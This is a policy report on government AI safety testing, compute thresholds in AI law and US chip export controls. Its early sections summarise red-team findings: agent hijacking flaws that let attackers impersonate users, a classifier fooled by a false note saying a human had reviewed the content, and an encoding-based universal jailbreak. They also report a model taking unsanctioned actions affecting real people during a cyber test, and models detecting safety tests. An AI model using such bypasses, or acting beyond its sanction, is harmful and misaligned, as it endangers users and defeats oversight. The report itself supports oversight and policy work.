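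Fixing a flaw is much stronger evidence that a developer acts on test results than mentioning the tests, and both companies described several fixes in 2025. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports before and around the releases of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. Some reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its classifiers. One set of weaknesses had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering the moderation system. OpenAI said that by the end, AISI considered the full set of safeguards substantially stronger.

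CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections seemed to block any attack. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. CAISI had received early access, but it was testing the released product when it found the flaws, so its work protected existing users but did not prevent a flawed launch.

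Anthropic reports fixing weaknesses both before and after release. Testers found that material could get past an early classifier if it carried a false note saying a human had reviewed it, and the company patched the weakness. They also found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges by encoding them, and the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. This redesign is perhaps the best evidence that government testing can lead a developer to do more than patch individual flaws.

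These accounts are obviously biased, since both companies wanted to show that voluntary cooperation works. But the companies also had to admit to serious weaknesses, and the institutes support their main claims. NIST says the accounts describe "concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". AISI also welcomed the accounts and pointed readers to them. There is good evidence that government tests lead developers to repair safeguards.

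The repairs do not last long, though. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release on AISI's first trends report of December 2025, reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way to bypass every system it tested.

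The 2026 models fit the same pattern. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security company Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Before releasing the model, OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

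### Has a test ever delayed a release?

No public account shows a developer delaying or cancelling a launch because of a finding by AISI or CAISI. Neither company mentioned such a case in its 2025 account, although both had good reason to advertise one. AISI's findings changed the safeguards that shipped with GPT-5.6, but OpenAI released the model while AISI still expected more jailbreaks.

The American government delayed GPT-5.6, and in June 2026 it blocked Mythos 5 and Fable 5. These decisions show that a government can hold up a release, but they provide little evidence about the effect of its testers, since CAISI was only peripherally involved in both, according to Transformer.

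Some delays may have gone unnoticed. A company that postpones a launch by a week to fix a jailbreak has no duty to announce the delay, and may never have made the planned date public. But a developer that accepted a long delay on an institute's advice would probably want credit for it.

In AISI's July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, and those actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, its normal practice for cyber tests at the time, and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally available models. Ticong reports that Anthropic then tightened its containment and monitoring and paused some external cyber evaluations, which reduced outside testing for a time.

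### Tests that come too late or not at all

An institute cannot influence the launch of a model it has not seen. AISI could have found problems in Mythos 5.1 after its release, but by then Anthropic had chosen the launch safeguards.

Having too little time can be nearly as bad as having no access. If CAISI had stopped work on ChatGPT Agent after its first analysis, it would have concluded that both flaws were harmless. OpenAI thinks continuing collaboration can achieve more than a single test before launch. The White House's request that American officials test new models first may therefore weaken AISI's tests, even if AISI receives the models later.

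CAISI can evaluate a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's agreement, but it does so after release, too late to change what was released. In July 2026 AISI published a preliminary joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. A separate AISI study found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

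These tests mainly help governments learn how soon an ability now confined to a few closed models may become available to everyone. The results may also influence buyers, and a developer could use them for its next model. As with other evaluations, one problem is that models may detect that they are being tested. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this.

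### Why is the cause so hard to establish?

The public sees only some cases, because developers choose which models and documents to share with institutes and which findings to describe in their model cards. A company may be more willing to publicise a flaw it has fixed than a warning it has ignored.

Developers also test their models themselves and hire other outsiders. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work across three campaigns to test its biological safeguards in 2025. For GPT-5.6, it used computing power equal to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists tests by the two institutes and the independent evaluator METR, along with expert consultations and Anthropic's own research. If a safeguard improves, outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whose work improved it.

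With the Mythos models, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic acted on AISI's findings. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, four weeks after AISI published its incident report on 4 August. AISI's findings might have contributed to the improvement, but four weeks is a short time to change a model's training, and Anthropic may already have been working on the problem.

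There is no suitable group of untested models to compare with the tested ones. Only a few companies build frontier models, and those that refuse a test probably differ in other ways from those that accept. The closest case is Mythos 5.1, which AISI did not test, although it tested the models before and after it. But American organisations tested Mythos 5.1, and one model is not enough to support a conclusion.

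Records of individual flaws are more useful for now. When an institute reports a specific attack and the developer blocks it the next day, the report almost certainly caused the repair. It is uncertain whether the company would have found the flaw on its own, and how soon. Developers could help answer that by having an institute and their own staff search the same safeguard separately, then publishing how many flaws both teams found. A small overlap would mean the institute was catching problems the company had missed.

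## Why regulate computing power, and where do the legal thresholds fall?

Safety institutes depend on developers' consent, but governments can also track chips to see who is training large models. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The main dispute now is whether the thresholds they chose still cover the right models.

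### What makes chips a good point of control

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute. One is that it is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, looks at how detection might work in practice. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use, mostly for billing. Researchers have trained programs to identify AI training from signals like these, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the customers in those tests weren't disguising their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who do. Power use alone is also not enough to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

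Compute is also excludable, because a seller can refuse to deliver a chip and a cloud company can close an account. Sastry and colleagues call it quantifiable, meaning easy to measure, report and verify. Developers can measure their own compute easily enough, but verifying their figures is harder. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and Ansari found that none of them had an independent technical way to check.

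The last property is the concentrated supply chain. A handful of companies dominate chip design, chip manufacture and the production of the machines that print the finest circuits, and newcomers cannot quickly replace them. Ansari warns that this advantage for regulators is shrinking as chipmaking spreads, while some of the tools needed to use it are still years away.

Sastry and colleagues give examples of all three uses of compute. For visibility, governments could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of AI chips. Allocation could mean steering chips towards beneficial projects, spreading capacity between countries, or slowing AI progress as a whole. Enforcement could mean requiring several parties to consent before a risky training run starts, or using features built into the chips. The 19 authors disagreed about which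 of these measures, if any, would be desirable.

They also warn that monitoring could expose private data or trade secrets, and that control over chips could concentrate power. They add that some harmful models, especially narrow ones built for a single purpose, need so little compute that these measures would miss them. One guardrail they propose is to exclude small-scale computing from regulation, which requires the law to define where small-scale ends.

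### How to count the operations

Lawmakers draw that line in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. For a typical language model, a short formula gives the training total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights. The 6 is roughly the number of operations needed per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

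Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which the research group Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25.

The same arithmetic shows how much hardware a threshold implies. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, but the developer gets 40% of that in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for other chips. Each chip then delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. Finishing the run in 100 days would take about 29,000 chips.

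A run of 10^25 FLOP needs only 2,900 chips for the same period. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent (an assumption, since prices vary a lot), the smaller run costs about $14 million and the larger one about $140 million. A well-funded start-up could therefore probably pay for a run at the European threshold, but a run at the Californian threshold would probably require a company that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars.

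The formula has limits. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula should count only those. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model uses compute to produce many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Outsiders also need the parameter and token counts, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

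### What crossing a line triggers

| Rule | Line | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model; duties are heavier above $500 million in revenue | In force |
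| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test | Duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | The developer had to notify the government and share safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless there is reason to think otherwise. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models above the threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can put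 a model below the threshold in the same class if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent.

According to National Law Review, California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All of them must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, described in a California Assembly committee analysis as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The same analysis notes that the law sets no standard for the framework's content. A developer must explain whether and how it manages these risks, but it could in principle meet that requirement by reporting that it does very little.

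New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act whose threshold combined compute with training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report, finds that all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

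A legislature can also set its threshold in dollars instead of FLOP. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Accountants can check spending more easily than an operation count, but the price of the same training run falls from year to year.

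Besides its 10^26 threshold for training runs, President Biden's 2023 order set a much lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, in an attempt to deal with narrow but dangerous models. It also required owners to report computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the cluster threshold was reasonably consistent with the main training threshold. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that governments can administer this kind of reporting, although it was not in force long enough for anyone to learn how honest the reports would be.

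### Does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is the best-known critic of these thresholds. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she denies that risk rises steadily or predictably with training compute. Much of the risk depends on how people use the model after training.

The simplest reason to doubt compute thresholds is that algorithms improve. If a better method produces the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, a model that would have been above the threshold last year can fall below it this year and be just as dangerous. Over time, increasingly capable models can therefore fall below a fixed threshold, even as bigger budgets push more models over it.

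Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model trains on a large model's outputs and picks up much of the large model's skill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that this separates a model's abilities from the training run that originally produced them. A regulator who counts only the compute used to train the small model misses most of the relevant compute.

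Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so a law that counts cumulative compute includes it. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can improve performance a lot while adding very little to the FLOP total. The chips also need to exchange updates less often in this kind of training, so developers can more easily spread the work over several sites, where it is harder to detect.

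None of the thresholds in the EU Act, the 2023 order or Britain's voluntary approach counts inference, the computing done when someone uses the finished model. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and keeping the best. Ansari gives an illustrative example in which an ability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer uses more inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of four units of inference compute to one of training, though much of that inference goes to serving many customers and doesn't make the model more capable.

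Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers on AI governance, argue that compute should serve as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, including tests of its abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Ansari similarly sees thresholds as a useful pre-screen but not a complete regime.

Compute is a useful filter because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas no one can test a model's abilities until the model exists. California's legislature evidently cared about this predictability. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists the factors that officials must weigh when they propose changes to the definitions in SB 53, including whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply, whether the test is simple and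 whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two but badly on the third, because most laboratories keep their totals secret.

A compute threshold is defensible as a first filter only if it errs towards including harmless models. Testing a harmless model takes some of the developer's time and money, but if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the law requires no closer look at all. The threshold should therefore be low, and by that standard 10^26 now looks too high.

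The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic, whose co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and some used much less compute. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. He concluded that regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

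SB 53 has already failed to cover at least one serious case. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote it as a state senator, called this a mistake. McCandlish makes a similar complaint about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. Europe's law is less likely to miss such cases because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

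### How many models cross each line?

Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, identifies 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. Of the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative) were above 10^26 FLOP.

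Those figures are less certain than they look. If a developer has published enough information, Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of parameters and tokens, or from the chips used and the length of the run. Otherwise it often estimates compute from benchmark scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute, treating it as unknown, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which is above the European threshold, but the model actually used 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI did not try to give a number for o1 and other "reasoning" models, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use when they are run.

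Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law provides for an annual review partly because more and more developers might cross the threshold, including some it was not meant to cover. McCandlish's disclosure suggests the opposite danger, that a threshold chosen to cover only the leading developers may miss many of their leading models.

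Leading models may also differ widely in training compute. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, associates leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If he and McCandlish are both right, models of comparable ability now differ more than tenfold in training compute, and no single threshold can be set just below the frontier. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

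### Have developers trained below a line to avoid duties?

There is no documented case of a developer deliberately evading a compute threshold. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that describes four ways a developer could do so: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model after training, and relying on unusually heavy inference. All four also have ordinary commercial uses because they save money, so a developer that uses one and ends up below a threshold may not have been trying to avoid the law.

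If many developers were keeping their models below the threshold to avoid regulation, there should be a cluster of models just under it. The public estimates are too rough to reveal one, since they are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to move a model from 8 × 10^24 to well above 10^25. On these rough estimates, six models on Epoch AI's list fall between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold. They include Mistral Large, from a French company that had good reason to know where the threshold was. But the list ends before the EU could enforce any of these duties, so it shows little about how developers behave now.

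Anthropic does not appear to have trained smaller models to avoid regulation. Most of its 2026 models fell below California's threshold, which the company had supported as a starting point. But since June 2026 it has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, and McCandlish expects that this could affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company that had trained smaller models to escape the law would be unlikely to disclose that they fell below the threshold and ask for the gap to be closed. Anthropic more likely found ways to train good models with less computing power.

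### Up or down?

Sacks thinks a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he made the point in October about a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, saying the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The cost figures above partly support him, because many start-ups can afford a run that costs about $14 million at today's prices, and the price will fall. A revenue test like California's would answer most of this objection, because it would spare start-ups the heavier duties while keeping the threshold low enough to catch efficient models from large companies. It would also let through a dangerous model from a small company, which is a real drawback but probably an acceptable one for now.

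California may come to rely less on the threshold. The California Department of Technology took public comments on the definitions in SB 53 until June 2026. In a separate report in November, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of a model's development. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these as recommendations, and legislators would have to turn them into law.

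Most advocates of an international treaty want thresholds to do much more than filter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include numerical thresholds. The strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10^22, while two others would set the ban at 10^27. This thousandfold disagreement over where to prohibit training suggests that there is not yet a scientific basis for any particular number.

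In Europe, the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, recommended 10^26 with regular reviews. The Commission can change the threshold on its own, and the AI Act requires it to do so when the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had not committed to an update,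 even though tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

The delay may have helped Europe. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have escaped the presumption, and officials would have had to designate them one at a time. Bengio's combination looks better than a simple increase, because the Commission could keep a low threshold and give developers a quick way to show that a particular model above it should be exempt.

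## What do export controls on chips do to the developers they target?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so export controls have a longer record of enforcement than any other part of compute governance. The controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but the best Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

### From a listed chip to a refused licence

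The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled goods, which includes chips whose performance exceeds certain limits. Anyone sending a listed chip to China needs a licence, as does anyone selling one to a company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same rules apply to Iran, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo.

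Officials judge each application under a policy set in advance. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, or "case-by-case review", which starts without that presumption. The controls also reach chips made outside the United States, as most of Nvidia's are, because the United States claims legal authority over foreign goods made with certain American technology.

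The penalties fall mainly on sellers and middlemen. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a deliberate violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the sale. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the chairman of the House committee on China as saying that a $2.5 billion smuggling case would be the largest export control violation in American history. The Chinese developer that receives the chips is usually out of reach of American courts, but it risks losing its supply of chips or being added to the Entity List.

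### The score, and a chip designed to stay under it

The main measure of a chip is its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in a calculation. Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length makes the results for different formats roughly comparable. For Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, and its H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, the scores at 8 bits are:

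H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the same score as the H100 but slower connections, and sold it legally in China.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the connection speed test and added one for "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It also required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below the main limit, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This lower tier began at a score of 2,400, or at a density of 3.2 for chips scoring 1,600 or more.

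| | H100 | H20 | Where the 2023 limits began |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score (TPP)** | 15,832 | 2,368 | 2,400 for the lower tier, 4,800 for the upper |
| **Score per square millimetre** | 19.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 for the lower tier, 5.92 for the upper |
| **Memory speed, terabytes per second** | 3.35 | 4.0 | No limit |

The H20's score is 1.3% below the lower tier's threshold, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Its score is about 85% lower than the H100's, so the rule did make the chip much worse for training. But the score leaves out memory. The H20 moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can write its answers.

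Chinese companies could therefore still buy a good chip for running models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that chips suited to deployment kept reaching China because American officials took months to act on warnings. The US government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, and that summer it agreed to let sales resume.

### From a worldwide scheme to licences for China

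In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to extend its controls to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, revised the controls on chips and added one on the weights of some advanced closed models. It would have sorted countries into tiers with different licensing terms. After industry and American allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally removed most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

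In the meantime, it was unclear which parts of the controls still applied. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that for about 18 months, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, without a licence. Trump administration officials disputed that this gap existed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, supports the officials' position, stating that the licence requirement has applied to those subsidiaries since November 2023. If that is right, any unlicensed sales during those months were illegal, but it is hard to enforce a requirement when sellers can plausibly say they did not know about it.

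By then the government had loosened the rules for China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved the Nvidia H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it scores below 21,000 and its memory speed, which officials now also considered, is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 has about the same score as the H100, nearly seven times the H20's.

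To get a licence, the exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. These terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore are still subject to a presumption of denial, so the company can more easily get an H200 licensed for Beijing than for Singapore.

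The new policy seems to have produced many licences but few deliveries. House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. Beijing had been pressing Chinese companies since 2025 to buy domestic chips, which may be part of the reason.

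### Renting the chips instead

Chinese developers that could not buy chips could often rent them. For example, a data centre in Malaysia would legally buy Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a customer in China, without the chips entering China. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that American officials were mapping these arrangements after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to them.

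The bureau restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. "Significant" means a total score above 12 million.

Dividing the limit of 12 million by the H100's score gives about 760 chips. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s would perform roughly 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That is enough for small research projects and modest customer services but not for training a frontier model. Morrison Foerster note that linked data centres count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading a connected cluster over several buildings. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for other customers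 and later reassigns them to Chinese customers.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sales. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says the rule aims to scrutinise sales to third-party data centres much more closely. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access.

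The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled soon after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia had acted slightly earlier. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

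### How a cloud company finds out who its customer is

These rules work only if the cloud company knows who is using its chips. Banks have long had to make similar "know your customer" checks. The company would collect a new customer's registration documents and payment details, trace its owners up to the ultimate parent, and compare the names with government lists. It would also add up the compute used by all accounts under the same parent, since a customer could otherwise stay below the limit by opening several accounts.

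The United States has added such checks to its chip licences in stages. In 2024 it created a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants might have to give officials detailed information about their customers and security. The January 2026 rule made exporters submit a list of remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

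A shell company with a local address and local directors can still pass a careless check. The November rule applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the end use. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so deliberately ignoring obvious signs is no defence. But a well-disguised customer may leave none.

### What Congress is about to add

Rules made by the bureau are easy to reverse, as the AI Diffusion Rule showed, and Congress has moved to put stricter ones into statute. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, sets out three bills that congressional leaders had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill:

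- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block other licences.
- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks or inventories for advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's version, quoted by Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.
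- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), citing Politico, notes that he had not publicly supported them before. None of the bills was law by 5 December, but their chances look good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. A separate bill on cloud services, the Remote Access Security Act, is pending.

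The administration may be less committed to the controls than Congress is. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between trading the controls for concessions from Beijing and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely than either.

### Scarce compute, and ways of stretching it

Chinese developers have said that they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could put a great deal into research. Executives have reasons to exaggerate such a shortage, for instance to explain a weaker model, but their companies' spending also suggests one. Downing reports that black-market prices for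 a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million.

One response has been to get more from each chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip with deliberately slow connections. Its engineers wrote software that moved data between chips while the chips were still calculating, which hid much of the delay. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total comes to:

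6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek thus built a model that competed with the best American ones of its time, using about a third of the training compute in the EU's threshold. The controls probably sped up some of Chinese developers' work on efficiency, but every developer benefits from training with less compute, and American companies could apply DeepSeek's published methods to far more chips.

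Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) finds that limits on the industry, together with Beijing's own priorities, have also led Chinese companies to pursue other kinds of progress.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia itself had followed the rules. It was the first time he had acknowledged such smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

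The size of the trade is very uncertain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much larger total for a longer period, with more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ending up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

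The routes by which restricted chips reach China are better documented than the number of chips that arrive. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces three routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers, in work for C4ADS, a research group that studies illicit networks. Chinese universities acquired restricted chips, traders sent them through Southeast Asia, and one importer with $4.6 billion of chips was already under American scrutiny. Government purchasing records are fairly strong evidence that a chip arrived, but they provide little information about the private companies that train China's leading models.

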